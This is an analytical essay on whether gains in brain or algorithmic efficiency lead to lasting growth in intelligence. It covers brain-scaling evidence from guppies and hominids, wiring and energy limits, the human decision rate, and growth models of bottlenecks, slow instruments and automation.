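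However, the large-brained guppy lines had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring. Their smaller guts fit Aiello and Wheeler's trade-off between brain and gut, unlike the results from the comparison of 100 mammal species. The large-brained fish didn't make up for their smaller guts by digesting food more efficiently.

A larger brain seems to have been a net disadvantage in a tank with regular meals and no predators. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* found that it helped females survive when predators were present but made no difference to males. The same neurons can therefore be worth the energy they use in one setting but not in another. This supports the idea behind equal returns. It also partly answers the charge of circularity, because it measures the value of a larger brain by survival and offspring.

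The slow growth of hominid brains also supports Yudkowsky's assumption that brain size stays near its best value. If both guppy lines moved equally, each changed by a little over 2% per generation. Even in their fastest period, hominid brains grew by an average of about 0.002% per 25-year generation, roughly a thousand times more slowly. Results from laboratory fish may not carry over to hominids, but Gingerich's figures also suggest that faster growth was possible. He estimates that hominid brain size typically changed by about 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next. Seven such changes in the same direction would have moved the average by about one standard deviation. Since hominid brains could probably have grown much faster than they did, their slow growth suggests that the best size was changing slowly.

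None of these experiments tests the mutation in Yudkowsky's example. The researchers selected for brain size, but his argument is about how brain size changes after brains become more efficient. To test that, someone would have to breed animals that do the same thinking on less energy, then let their brains evolve freely for many generations.

### Have human brains shrunk?

Human brains appear to have shrunk since the last ice age. DeSilva and colleagues dated the start of this decline to about 3,000 years ago, long after people began to farm. They suggested that people in large societies could rely on knowledge stored in writing and in other people's heads, so each person did not need as large a brain. They supported this by comparing humans to ants, but the ant evidence is mixed. According to *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants*, workers in some species with larger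 colonies have relatively larger brains.

Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, found no decline in the same data. More than half of the skulls came from the last hundred years, and only 23 dated from 5,000 to 1,000 years ago, when the change was supposed to have happened. When they replaced the individual skulls with an average for each century, so that the many recent ones would not dominate, the change 3,000 years ago disappeared. They concluded that human brain size has been stable for 300,000 years.

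In *Human brains have shrunk*, DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues (2023) replied that this method gives a single unusual skull from a poorly sampled century as much weight as hundreds from a well-sampled one. They corrected their data and added 16 skulls from the last several thousand years. They also pointed out that comparing ancient and modern skulls doesn't require any from the period in between. Their 136 human skulls from before 11,700 years ago average 1,458 cubic centimetres, whereas a separate collection of 5,288 recent skulls averages 1,349, a difference of 7.5%. They estimate the overall decline at 100 to 150 cubic centimetres.

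This comparison is good evidence that brains shrank, but it can't show when. It could also mislead if the ancient skulls came from an unusual mix of people. De Caro (2024), in a commentary on the reply, noticed that 25 skulls from a site in Algeria seemed to belong to about 20 men and 5 women. Men have larger skulls on average, so he removed this group. He inferred the sexes from how the sizes clustered, and other ancient samples could have the same problem. His averages still show a decline:

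| Age of the skulls in years | Number of skulls | Average capacity (cubic centimetres) |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 to 23,400 | 62 | 1,477 |
| 23,400 to 11,700 | 74 | 1,444 |
| 11,700 to 5,000 | 43 | 1,446 |
| 5,000 to just over 100 | 72 | 1,389 |
| About 100 | 10,363 | 1,341 |

De Caro thinks brains may have been shrinking gradually since our species began, because these averages lie close to a straight line. But he plots them against the logarithm of age, which stretches out recent times. On an ordinary time scale, about three quarters of the decline comes after the 11,700-to-5,000-year group, which is closer to what DeSilva's team proposed. When De Caro used individual skulls from before the last century instead of averages, age explained only 5% of the differences between them. A decline of 7 to 10% therefore seems likely, but its date is still in doubt.

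Smaller bodies can't account for most of the decline in brain size. DeSilva and colleagues cite an estimate that a 5 kg fall in average body weight would reduce brain volume by only 22 millilitres, less than a quarter of the observed decline. The other explanations correspond to terms in the formula for brain energy. If people can rely on what others know, their own thinking becomes less valuable (a lower v). If their diet gets worse, energy becomes harder to get (a higher p). If their brains become more efficient (a lower c) and ε is below 1, they need less energy for the thinking that is still worth doing.

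The last of these would be a direct example of a saving that the species did not fully reinvest. *Cross-Modality Information Transfer* suggests something similar, that symbolic thinking let people extract only the essentials from what they saw and heard, so the brain could process less data and shed tissue that used a lot of energy. *Shrunken Social Brains?* leaves open whether smaller brains were "doing more with less" or just had less to do.

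The timing is a problem for the symbolic explanation. People of the Upper Palaeolithic, the age of the European cave paintings, already thought in symbols, yet the 29 skulls from that period in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* average 1,499 millilitres, well above the modern figure. If the decline began only 3,000 years ago, brains stayed large for tens of thousands of years after the supposed improvement. The guppies suggest that brain size can respond much faster than that, so a more recent cause, such as reliance on other people's knowledge, fits better.

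## Which parts of a brain scale poorly

Yudkowsky supposes in a footnote that some part of a brain behaves like the hot dogs, but he doesn't name the part. Hominid brains tripled in size, so no part prevented that growth, though one could still have made each increase harder than the last. Biologists have proposed several candidates: the wiring between distant neurons, the time signals take to travel, energy, the width of the birth canal, and people's apparent inability to think about more than one thing at once.

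### Wiring

The outer sheet of the brain, a few millimetres thick, is grey matter, which holds the cell bodies of neurons and their local connections. Beneath it is white matter, made of the long fibres (axons) that carry signals between distant neurons. In 2000 Zhang and Sejnowski compared 59 species of mammals and found that white matter volume grows as grey matter volume to the power 1.23 (reported in Werbos and Wack, *Beyond scaling*, 2026). Doubling the grey matter therefore takes about 2.35 times as much white matter (2^1.23).

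Werbos and Wack explain this by geometry. Fibres that join points on a sheet have to run through the space beneath it, and a smooth ball with twice the surface area has 2.8 times the volume. Folding reduces the problem. By the figures in *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*, which compares 14 primate species, doubling the volume of the cerebrum adds about 80% to the surface area of the cortex, compared with 59% for a smooth ball.

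With an exponent of 1.23, doubling grey matter multiplies white matter by about 2.3, a much gentler rise than in the cost of hot dogs, which roughly quadruples when output doubles. White matter takes up less than 7% as much space as grey matter in the smallest insect-eating mammals and nearly 80% as much in whales and elephants. At this exponent, grey matter has to increase about 40,000-fold to raise the ratio that far. In the human brain the ratio is about 77%. Suppose a better algorithm let the human brain do the same thinking in 95% of its volume, and grey and white matter then grew by this rule until the brain was back to its old size. Grey matter would grow by 4.8%, compared with 5.3% if the two grew in proportion.

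This calculation probably makes growth look too easy, because large brains have fewer direct connections for their size. If every neuron had a fibre to every other, doubling the neurons would quadruple the fibres. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* describes how cows and other large mammals avoid this by grouping neurons with similar functions into modules, with few long fibres between them. The exponent comes from brains that already save fibre this way, so it leaves out any thinking ability lost as a result. There may be some loss, since people with more direct links between brain areas tend to have higher IQs and better working memory. But these are correlations, and the working-memory study had only 29 subjects.

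The amount of wiring a brain needs also differs between groups of animals. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* finds that as the number of neurons in the cortex increases, the cortex grows much faster in rodents than in primates. *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* gives the relation between white and grey matter in 18 species of monkeys and apes, including humans.

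| What grows | Relative to | Animals | Exponent | Effect of a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White matter | Grey matter | 59 mammals | 1.23 | × 2.35 |
| White matter | Grey matter | 18 monkeys and apes | 1.18 | × 2.27 |
| Whole cortex | Neurons | Rodents | 1.65 | × 3.1 |
| Whole cortex | Neurons | Primates | 0.97 | × 1.96 |
| White matter | Neurons | Rodents | 2.01 | × 4.0 |
| White matter | Neurons | Primates | 1.08 | × 2.1 |

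In rodents, the amount of white matter per neuron rises steeply as the brain gains neurons. In primates it stays nearly flat, because most neurons stay small as the brain grows and a smaller fraction of them keep long-range connections. A human brain holds 86 billion neurons in 1.4 kilograms, while a brain built to the rodent pattern would need 45 kilograms for the same number. The steep rise is therefore a property of the rodent design, and primates evolved a different one.

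In a chip, too, the energy needed to send a signal along a wire grows with the wire's length, as *Energy Scaling Advantages of Resistive Memory Crossbar Based Computation* explains. The exponents above don't apply to chips, though, because engineers can choose the layout and don't have to fit it inside a skull.

### Signal delay

Signals take longer to cross a larger brain unless the axons get thicker. According to Scientific American, doubling an axon's width doubles the energy it uses but makes its signals only about 40% faster. Speed therefore grows as the square root of width, so if the distance between two neurons doubles, an axon has to be four times as wide to carry the signal in the same time. It then uses four times the energy per millimetre over twice the length, so it uses eight times as much in total.

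This requirement is steeper than the one for hot dogs, but it holds only for bare axons. Many long axons have a fatty coating called myelin, which speeds up signals and makes their speed rise roughly in proportion to the axon's width. Animals with larger brains do have thicker axons, but not thick enough to make up for the added distance, so signals arrive later. In the human brain, signals between the two hemispheres take from a few milliseconds along thick motor fibres to more than 15 along thin prefrontal ones.

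Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that several brain rhythms still have similar frequencies in mammals whose brains differ several thousandfold in volume. Buzsáki, Logothetis and Singer suggest that a small number of thick, fast axons makes this possible. If they are right, an animal can limit the resources it uses for speed by having fast axons only where timing matters.

Smaller neurons would shorten the distances, but the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that axons can't get much thinner. An axon fires when protein channels in its wall open, and heat sometimes opens a channel by accident. This makes no difference in a wide axon, but it can set off a false signal in one only 150 to 200 nanometres across. The thinnest axons in the brain probably misfire about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would misfire more than 100 times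 a second.

That limit comes from the proteins, so it doesn't apply to other materials. Light in an optical fibre covers about 3,000 kilometres in the 15 milliseconds that a slow signal takes to cross a human brain. But a machine's steps are also far shorter than a neuron's. If a processor takes a step every nanosecond, a signal in the fibre travels only 20 centimetres per step, so distant parts of a large computer still have to wait for each other.

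### Energy

Brains use a lot of energy, but the amount per neuron hardly rises as brains get larger. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) estimates that glucose use per neuron varies by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates, including humans. A brain's total energy use is therefore roughly proportional to its number of neurons. Energy use per unit of volume even falls as brains get larger. *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences* (Karbowski, 2007) finds that total energy use grows as brain volume to the power 0.86, so a brain with twice the volume uses about 82% more energy.

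Constant energy use per neuron doesn't imply constant energy use per unit of thinking. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* points out that neurons in large brains are generally larger and less active. So a neuron in a large brain may use as much energy as one in a small brain but send fewer signals. Nobody knows how much thinking is lost this way, if any, because a neuron with more connections may convey more with each signal.

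An animal's total energy supply limits it. Scientific American reports Herculano-Houzel's view that great apes, with 20 to 40 billion neurons, use about 9% of their calories on the brain and have to forage for up to eight hours a day. An ape that needs more calories runs out of daylight, much as the household runs out of its 54 units of effort, so saving energy would help it. If each added neuron used as much energy as the existing ones, Yudkowsky's mutation would let a human brain support about 4.5 billion more neurons without using more energy than before.

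The benefit of saving energy also depends on which work uses less of it. Levy and Calvert estimated in 2021 that communication between neurons takes 35 times as much energy as computation in the human cortex, a result that *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* cites. If computation took no energy, the cortex could do only 2.9% more of both on the same energy. If communication took just 10% less energy, it could do 10.8% more of both. Scientific American puts communication at four fifths of the cortex's energy, a much lower share, perhaps because researchers define the two categories differently. On either figure, an algorithm that sends fewer messages should save more energy than one that simplifies the work inside each neuron.

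Chips also use much of their energy on communication. According to figures cited in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, fetching two numbers from memory can take roughly 64,000 times as much energy as adding them, a problem related to the memory wall. But using a large share of the energy doesn't mean that communication scales poorly, because each additional message could take the same energy as the last.

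Human neurons may offer an example of the reinvestment Yudkowsky asks about. Researchers measured the ion channels in one type of cortical neuron in ten mammals, from shrews to humans. In nine species, larger neurons had more channels in each patch of membrane. Human neurons had far fewer than this pattern predicts, which reduces the energy they use. Werbos and Wack propose that the energy saved may have gone into long-distance wiring. This proposal is a guess, and their paper's wider scheme of four levels of brain architecture is also speculative.

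### The birth canal

Walking upright favours a narrow pelvis, and a baby with a larger head might not fit through it. If this is what limits human brains, better algorithms would help by freeing neurons for other uses, but the head would have to stay the same size. A larger head would barely reduce evolutionary fitness up to some size, beyond which fitness would fall steeply.

The birth canal may not limit the size of adult brains. A newborn's brain is less than a third of its adult size, so a species could have larger adult brains by growing them more after birth. The pelvis may not limit even the newborn's brain. Birth may instead come when the fetus needs more energy than its mother can supply, in which case a wider pelvis wouldn't by itself allow a larger brain at birth. Scientific American describes the birth canal limit as speculation among anthropologists and considers the limits on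 neurons more fundamental. In any case, the birth canal limit doesn't apply to machines.

### One choice at a time

The last candidate is the speed at which people choose what to do. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, so 10 bits pick out one of 1,024 possibilities.

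A fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit once the reader knows what came before, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. The estimate ignores how hard the typist strikes each key, because that doesn't change the text.

To check whether slow fingers were to blame, Zheng and Meister looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, and a record holder took 5.5 seconds to memorize one, which is 11.8 bits a second without much movement. These are some of the other rates they collected:

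| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits | 4.9 |
| Playing Tetris at the highest level | 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Memorizing a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking | 39 |

The senses take in far more information than behaviour expresses. One light-sensitive cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, and the 6 million cones in one eye about 1.6 billion. The ratio of sensory input to behaviour is roughly 100 million, so the table's range of 5 to 45 matters little.

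The rate depends on which differences an observer counts. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites estimates that speech carries 39 bits a second measured by sounds and about 13 measured by words. The choice matters even more for movement. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculates that describing the position of 14 groups of joints ten times a second takes about 465 bits a second. But this figure treats every position as equally likely and independent of the one before, whereas the movement of a walking leg is very predictable. Treating English letters the same way would put the typist's rate above 40 bits a second.

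The estimate does not cover unconscious movement. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the finding "airtight" for conscious tasks but said that processes such as walking could show much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's summary of his comments to the press, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Lam and Zénon had already objected, in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (2021), that the case for a constant human rate rested on simple tasks with a few separate choices. The estimate is best read as a rate for deliberate choices in tasks with clear right answers.

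Zheng and Meister think the rate is low because people make such choices one after another. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, although considering them together would help greatly. The brain doesn't seem to be short of neurons. One simulated circuit that reproduces many features of simple decisions has only 2,000 neurons, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. Zheng and Meister suggest that brains work this way because the first ones steered animals towards food, and an animal can move in only one direction at a time.

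If neurons aren't the limiting part, freeing some of them wouldn't let a person make choices faster. Serial choice is therefore the closest match to Yudkowsky's footnote, but the match has two weaknesses. First, nobody has identified the limiting part, and Zheng and Meister allow that switching between thousands of small tasks might take billions of neurons. Second, bits per second don't measure how good a choice is. A chess player who picks one of 32 possible moves supplies 5 bits whether the move is brilliant or terrible, so extra neurons might improve the move without raising the rate.

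### Would a faster link help?

Elon Musk has said that people have "a bandwidth problem" because communicating through their fingers is too slow, and that his company Neuralink should solve it by connecting brains to computers. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with the computer at about 10 bits a second, so a telephone would work as well.

The add-a-little test gives different results for different people. One brain implant lets paralysed users write 90 characters a minute by imagining handwriting, which is 1.5 bits a second. Another decodes attempted speech at 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits a second by the typist's measure. The link is the limiting input for these users, and a better one could raise their output several times before it reached the typist's rate. People with working hands are not limited by the lack of such a link. *Comparison of Point-and-Click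 Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* found that people pointing at targets managed 0.3 to 0.5 bits a second with a brain–computer interface and 4.8 to 6.4 with a mouse.

Even a perfect link would help that person only as much as typing delays their thinking. Suppose someone writes a letter in 10 minutes, spending 6 deciding what to say and 4 typing it. By Amdahl's law, an instant link would cut the time to 6 minutes, making the work 1.67 times faster. If the writer already plans each sentence while typing the one before, the gain could be even smaller.

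Faster or sharper senses face the same limit, since the eye already supplies far more information than anyone uses. Better senses help when they provide information the brain lacked, as glasses do. Zheng and Meister argue that a blind person may gain more from a computer that describes the scene in words than from an implant that sends raw images to the eye. They note that after decades of work on such implants, all the patients were still legally blind.

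Jiang gives another reason why more electrodes might not mean more communication. An implant can pick up words that the user is reading silently, considering or deliberately holding back. The user has to confirm which words to express, and recording more brain activity adds more words to confirm. Software that predicts the intended word can remove some of these confirmations, so Jiang expects real gains at first and smaller ones later.

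All the measurements behind this prediction come from people using their bodies in the ordinary way. Jiang points out that these measurements can't rule out a faster stream of plans inside the brain, and calls the size of that stream an open empirical question. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that neural engineering may never get past the limit. He also said that nobody knows why the limit exists.

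The limit on how fast a brain can make choices needn't limit what those choices achieve. In an example from Zheng and Meister, a paralysed person tells an exoskeleton to "sip beer", and the machine works out the movements. A few bits then produce an action that would otherwise take many instructions, even though the brain is no faster than before.

### Brains and machines

Zheng and Meister don't expect machines to share the limit on choices. They mention that programs playing the video game StarCraft against people had to be slowed to a human rate of actions. Users of the forum LessWrong argued at length about whether machines share the brain's limits on energy.

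Yudkowsky wrote that the brain uses about half a million times the thermodynamic minimum energy for its computation, and inferred that much more efficient minds are possible. Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, replied that this compares the brain with the wrong minimum. He argued that a synapse does something closer to multiplying two quantities than to flipping a switch, that multiplying takes far more energy, and that the brain's connections also use energy. He thinks no conventional computer could do much better than the brain, and cites as evidence that chips have not caught up with it even though they are nearing the limits of miniaturization. He concludes that if the brain's hardware and algorithms are both nearly as good as possible, an AI has little room to improve itself.

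Another user disputed the physics in a post titled "The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation". The commenter habryka objected instead that a superintelligence could "just make a brain the size of a factory". A human brain runs on about 12 watts, so a one-gigawatt power station could supply 83 million of them. If a machine needed a thousand times as much energy for the same thinking, the station could still power the equivalent of 83,000 brains. A later commenter said Cannell had accepted that energy isn't a tight constraint on early human-level AI, but expected it to become a larger part of the cost.

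Cannell and habryka are partly answering different questions. Cannell's argument, if his physics is right, limits how much thinking a machine can get from each unit of energy. It doesn't limit how much energy the machine's owner can buy, whereas an animal's skull and stomach limit how much energy its brain can use. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023) claims that total energy is also a limit for machines, because a superintelligence on present chips would need far more than civilization can supply. That claim depends on how much computation a superintelligence needs, and the paper warns that expressing a brain's work in computer operations may be a mistake.

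Habryka in turn assumes that a brain the size of a factory would think in proportion to its size. This is reasonable if the work divides into many separate problems, as it would for 83,000 researchers who seldom need to talk. If the machine must work on one problem as a single mind, its distant parts have to exchange results, and wiring and delay again become constraints.

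## What a bottleneck does to growth that feeds on itself

The household in Yudkowsky's example has a fixed amount of effort available each day, so free buns give it at most one extra meal. If people can work more when they eat more, that extra meal also helps produce some of the next day's food, and the gain might compound.

Suppose each meal supplies 10 units of effort for the next round of cooking, and the household can eat fractions of a meal. Yudkowsky doesn't take his example this far. Each meal takes as much effort as before, so n meals take n(n + 3)/2 units. A household that eats 9 meals has 90 units for the next round, enough for 12 meals. Those supply 120 units, enough for about 14.1 meals, and the following rounds bring 15.3 and 16.1. Output settles at 17 meals, which supply exactly the 170 units needed to cook the next 17.

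When buns become free, n meals take only n(n + 1)/2 units, and the balance moves from 17 meals to 19. The household goes from 17 meals to 17.9, then to 18.5 and 18.7, and keeps getting closer to 19. The bun factory raises the limit once, by two meals, but doesn't start lasting growth.

Reinvestment still makes the factory more valuable. With a fixed budget of 170 units, free buns would raise output by 5.6%. Because the extra meals supply extra effort, the final gain is 11.8%. The earlier rule for an input that becomes free had an exponent of 1/α, where α measures how steeply the cost of the limiting input rises. If effort is proportional to output, the exponent becomes 1/(α − 1). For an input with a 10% share, the gains are:

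| α | Gain with a fixed budget | Gain with reinvestment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 5.4% | 11% |
| 1.5 | 7.3% | 23% |
| 1.1 | 10% | 187% |

Reinvestment adds almost nothing when costs rise steeply. But if they rise very gently, a modest saving can nearly triple output before growth stops, so a ceiling on growth isn't necessarily near.

### Rising, flat and falling costs

The ceiling exists because each extra meal takes more effort to produce than the last. The table shows four households that start with 5 meals and get 10 units of effort from each meal, but differ in how much effort they need to produce meals.

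| Effort needed for n meals | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n(n + 3)/2 (rising cost per meal) | 5 | 8.6 | 11.7 | 13.9 | 15.2 |
| 6n (flat) | 5 | 8.3 | 13.9 | 23.1 | 38.6 |
| 12n (flat, but higher) | 5 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| 20√n (falling cost per meal) | 5 | 6.3 | 9.8 | 23.8 | 142 |

If the effort needed to make a meal stays constant, output changes by the same factor every round, as the number of neutrons does in a pile with a constant k. A meal supplies 10 units of effort, so the factor is 10/6 if a meal takes 6 units to make and 10/12 if it takes 12. Making buns effortless therefore changes the growth rate permanently. If a hot dog takes 5 units and a bun takes 1, it raises growth from 67% to 100% a round. If a hot dog takes 9.5 units and a bun takes 1, a meal takes slightly more effort than it supplies, and output shrinks by about 5%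 a round. With effortless buns, output grows by about 5% a round instead.

With falling costs, the growth rate rises from 25% in the first round to almost 500% in the fourth. But this household needs at least 4 meals to start growing. If it had begun with 3, it would have had 2.3 in the next round and 1.3 in the one after. Cutting all its costs by a sixth would lower the starting point to about 2.8 meals, so a household with 3 would grow instead of starving. A small saving can therefore decide whether a process with falling costs grows or dies out, while in a process with rising costs it only raises the level at which growth stops.

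The household with rising costs grows by 72% in the first round, the most of the four, but it later loses that lead.

### Why past growth can mislead

A process that needs two inputs in fixed proportions produces an even more misleading record when one input grows much faster than the other. Suppose output is the smaller of the two inputs, A and Z. A starts at 1 and doubles every period, while Z starts at 8 and grows by 10%.

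| Period | A | Z | Output | Growth | Share of Z in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 | 1 | | 13% |
| 1 | 2 | 8.8 | 2 | 100% | 23% |
| 2 | 4 | 9.7 | 4 | 100% | 41% |
| 3 | 8 | 10.6 | 8 | 100% | 75% |
| 4 | 16 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 46% | 100% |
| 5 | 32 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 10% | 100% |
| 6 | 64 | 14.2 | 14.2 | 10% | 100% |

Output doubles in each of the first three periods, then its growth slows to 10% within two more. A forecaster who extended the doublings would expect 64 units in period 6, but actual output would be 14.2. More data from the early periods wouldn't help, because early output would have been the same if Z had started at 8 million. The forecaster would have to measure how much of Z was unused.

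If the two inputs can partly replace each other, growth slows gradually, so the early declines give warning of the later ones. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 and equal weights, growth in the six periods would be 83%, 74%, 61%, 48%, 36% and 26%.

A record of slow growth can also be misleading. By period 6, A has reached 64, and most of it is useless. An invention that made Z unnecessary would immediately raise output from 14.2 to 64, and no one could have predicted that jump from the 10% growth in each of the two previous periods.

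### Spending on the limiting input

The household can raise its ceiling of 17 meals by making hot dogs cheaper. Halving their cost raises the ceiling to 35. A single improvement, however large, raises the ceiling only once. But if the cost of hot dogs falls by 5% every round, the ceiling rises by between 5% and 6% each time, and growth continues for as long as the improvements do.

Practice alone might bring such improvements. Suppose, leaving buns aside, that the effort for a round of hot dogs rises as the square of the number made, but falls by a fixed percentage whenever the total number the household has ever made doubles. If it falls by 29%, output has no ceiling, but its percentage growth shrinks towards zero. If it falls by half, output grows at a steady rate, and if it falls by more than half, growth accelerates. Accumulated knowledge can therefore overcome the rising effort if it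 builds up fast enough.

Moving money to the bottleneck helps less than we might expect if the bottleneck is hard to improve. In the two-speed example, suppose A and Z each get half of a research budget, and each advances in proportion to its funding. Once Z limits output, a sensible planner moves A's half to Z. Z then improves by 10% twice each period instead of once, so output grows by 21% per period. When the surplus of A runs out, the planner has to put about 12% of the budget back into A, and growth settles at about 18%. That is nearly twice the 10% rate before the money moved, but far below the first three periods, when output doubled each time.

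### Fast minds and slow instruments

Yudkowsky considers a case like this in his chapter on returns to speed. Some discoveries have to come after others, because nobody could invent the transistor before someone had discovered electricity. He notes that Intel did not hire twice as many researchers to get each generation of chips in half the time, and infers that much of its progress depended on steps in sequence. Computers can carry out long sequences quickly. He estimates that a processor from 2013 can perform about 10^14 steps in a row in a day. If people had made one statement every five seconds for 150,000 years, they would have made only about 10^12 statements. A processor's step is as simple as a multiplication, so the comparison covers only the number of steps, not the amount of thought in them.

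A fast mind may still have to wait for its experiments. Sensors and robot arms have improved more slowly than computers, and if both trends continued, researchers running on computers would soon spend most of their time waiting for equipment to finish. A few sciences are already in this position. Particle physicists depend on accelerators that take years to build, and doubling the speed of every astronomer would, in Yudkowsky's words, make them "twice as frustrated about telescope time". Mathematicians, by contrast, are limited only by their own thinking.

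He replies that instruments may be slow because nobody has had much reason to speed them up. Nobody can buy a faster brain for a researcher, so in most fields a faster instrument would sit idle while the researcher thinks. His evidence is that most laboratories close at night so that people can sleep, whereas astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their machines. If thinking became cheap, faster instruments would bring a higher return, so investment would shift to them.

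The dark laboratories are good evidence about which input is scarce now, but weaker evidence about what would happen if thinking became a thousand times faster. A laboratory that uses its instruments for 8 hours a day could at most triple their use by staying open all night, and after that it would need more instruments or better ones. Some of the dark laboratories are also in use overnight, because cell cultures are still growing in them.

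Yudkowsky accepts that moving investment to instruments doesn't guarantee fast progress. Building an instrument takes longer than rewriting an algorithm, and he compares this delay to the delayed neutrons that kept the Chicago pile's growth slow. When he wrote, some laboratories promised to make a protein fragment to order within 72 hours. A mind that needed one such order for each round of improvement could complete about 120 rounds a year, and a gain of 5% per round would compound to about 350-fold over that year. If each round required a new chip factory, it might wait several years for its first 5%. For this reason, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concentrates on improvements in software, which developers can use almost immediately.

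Yudkowsky's last reply is that a better thinker might need fewer experiments. He argues that people draw far too little from the data they already have, and that a superintelligence would start with huge amounts of it. He pictures an entire civilization thinking at high speed in a box "with slow Internet access", planning every use of its connection to get a faster one.

He mentions in a footnote that this has a limit, because a learner who can choose the questions may learn at a very different rate from one who has only the answers to old questions. Suppose a material melts at one of 1,000 possible temperatures. An experimenter who always tests the middle of the remaining range needs about 10 tests to find the melting point. Someone working from old tests at random temperatures would typically need many hundreds. More intelligence doesn't close that gap unless it lets the thinker work out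 the melting point from theory.

Yudkowsky's example of a problem that thought alone might solve was predicting the shape of a protein. He expected that if it did, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. Jones and Tonetti now cite the AI model AlphaFold as having solved protein folding. This partly supports him, since a computer makes the prediction without a new experiment. But AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades determining, and molecular factories have not followed. Their absence suggests that prediction was not the only obstacle, though it isn't a fair test of his claim about superintelligence, because AlphaFold is a specialized program that can't plan what to build.

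He concludes that thinking will very plausibly outpace instruments for a while, but that the wait may not seem long to humans. A three-day delivery would feel like more than 8,000 years to a mind running a million times faster than a person's.

### An economy with a slow sector

Growth theorists study the same problem for whole economies. In the simplest version of Baumol's cost disease, people want two goods in equal numbers. A worker can make a units of one or b units of the other, and there are L workers. The number of pairs they can make is

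Y = L / (1/a + 1/b)

If a grows without limit, Y approaches bL. The growth rate of Y is the average of the growth rates of a and b, weighted by the share of workers making each good. Suppose a and b start equal, and a grows by 5% a year while b grows by 1%. Y grows by 3% at first. After 50 years, 87% of workers are in the slow sector and growth has fallen to 1.5%. After a century, it is below 1.1%.

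Baumol's bottleneck therefore slows growth to the pace of the slow sector. It would stop growth only if the slow sector never improved.

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, draw the line between intelligence and the physical world. Output depends on physical production P and intelligence production I, each of which combines labour with its own kind of capital:

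Y = f(P, I), with P = f(labour, physical capital) and I = f(labour, AI)

They treat P and I as complements. A brilliant recipe still needs a cook, and better teaching materials still need a teacher and a classroom. As I grows without limit, output approaches a fixed multiple of P. People whose work AI has taken over move into physical jobs, which raises P until everyone has moved. This raises the limit on output only once, as free buns do.

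The height of the ceiling depends heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti consider the case where machines become infinitely productive at work that makes up a third of GDP, or about half of all labour income. By their formula, output would rise to just under 1.2 times its old level if σ is 0.3, 1.5 times if σ is 0.5, and 3.4 times if σ is 0.75.

In Kording and Marinescu's model, the bottleneck stops the growth that comes from AI because the model assumes that intelligence can't replace physical production and that physical capital stays fixed while AI grows. When they instead let intelligence substitute for physical production, output keeps growing as AI accumulates. The assumption of fixed physical capital is easier to doubt, because an economy with unlimited intelligence would have good reason to spend its output on factories and robots. Physical production would then depend on how fast it could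 build them.

They also cite evidence that intelligence has diminishing returns today. For example, people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful, and among the highest earners cognitive ability declines slightly as income rises. This is weak evidence about machines, because it only compares people, whose intelligence varies within a narrow range and who all have the same number of hands and hours in the day.

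### When machines take over the slow tasks

Baumol's sectors are fixed, but machines often take over work that people used to do. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, therefore divide production into tasks and let machines do a growing fraction of them, β. Jones and Tonetti give a simple version of such a model. With K units of capital, L workers and a σ of 0.5, and with machines and workers equally productive, it becomes

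Y = 1 / (β²/K + (1 − β)²/L)

Output can't exceed L/(1 − β)², however much capital there is. This limit is 4L if machines do half of the tasks, 100L if they do 90%, and 10,000L if they do 99%. It rises because the same number of people concentrate on fewer tasks. If machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks every year, the limit rises by about 2% a year, even though nobody gets better at any task.

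If β reaches 1, the term for labour disappears and output equals K. The economy can then use its output to build more capital, which produces proportionately more output, so growth no longer depends on the number of workers. Until then, the bottleneck in this model slows growth to a rate set by the pace of automation. Aghion, Jones and Jones hold the productivity of people and machines constant and take the pace of automation as given, so growth stops only if automation does.

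In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation depends on growth. New ideas improve machines faster than they improve people, so machines take over more tasks. This raises output, part of which goes into finding more ideas. Jones and Tonetti simulate three futures. In one, people always have to do 3% of the tasks. In another, the human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. In the third, machines eventually do everything.

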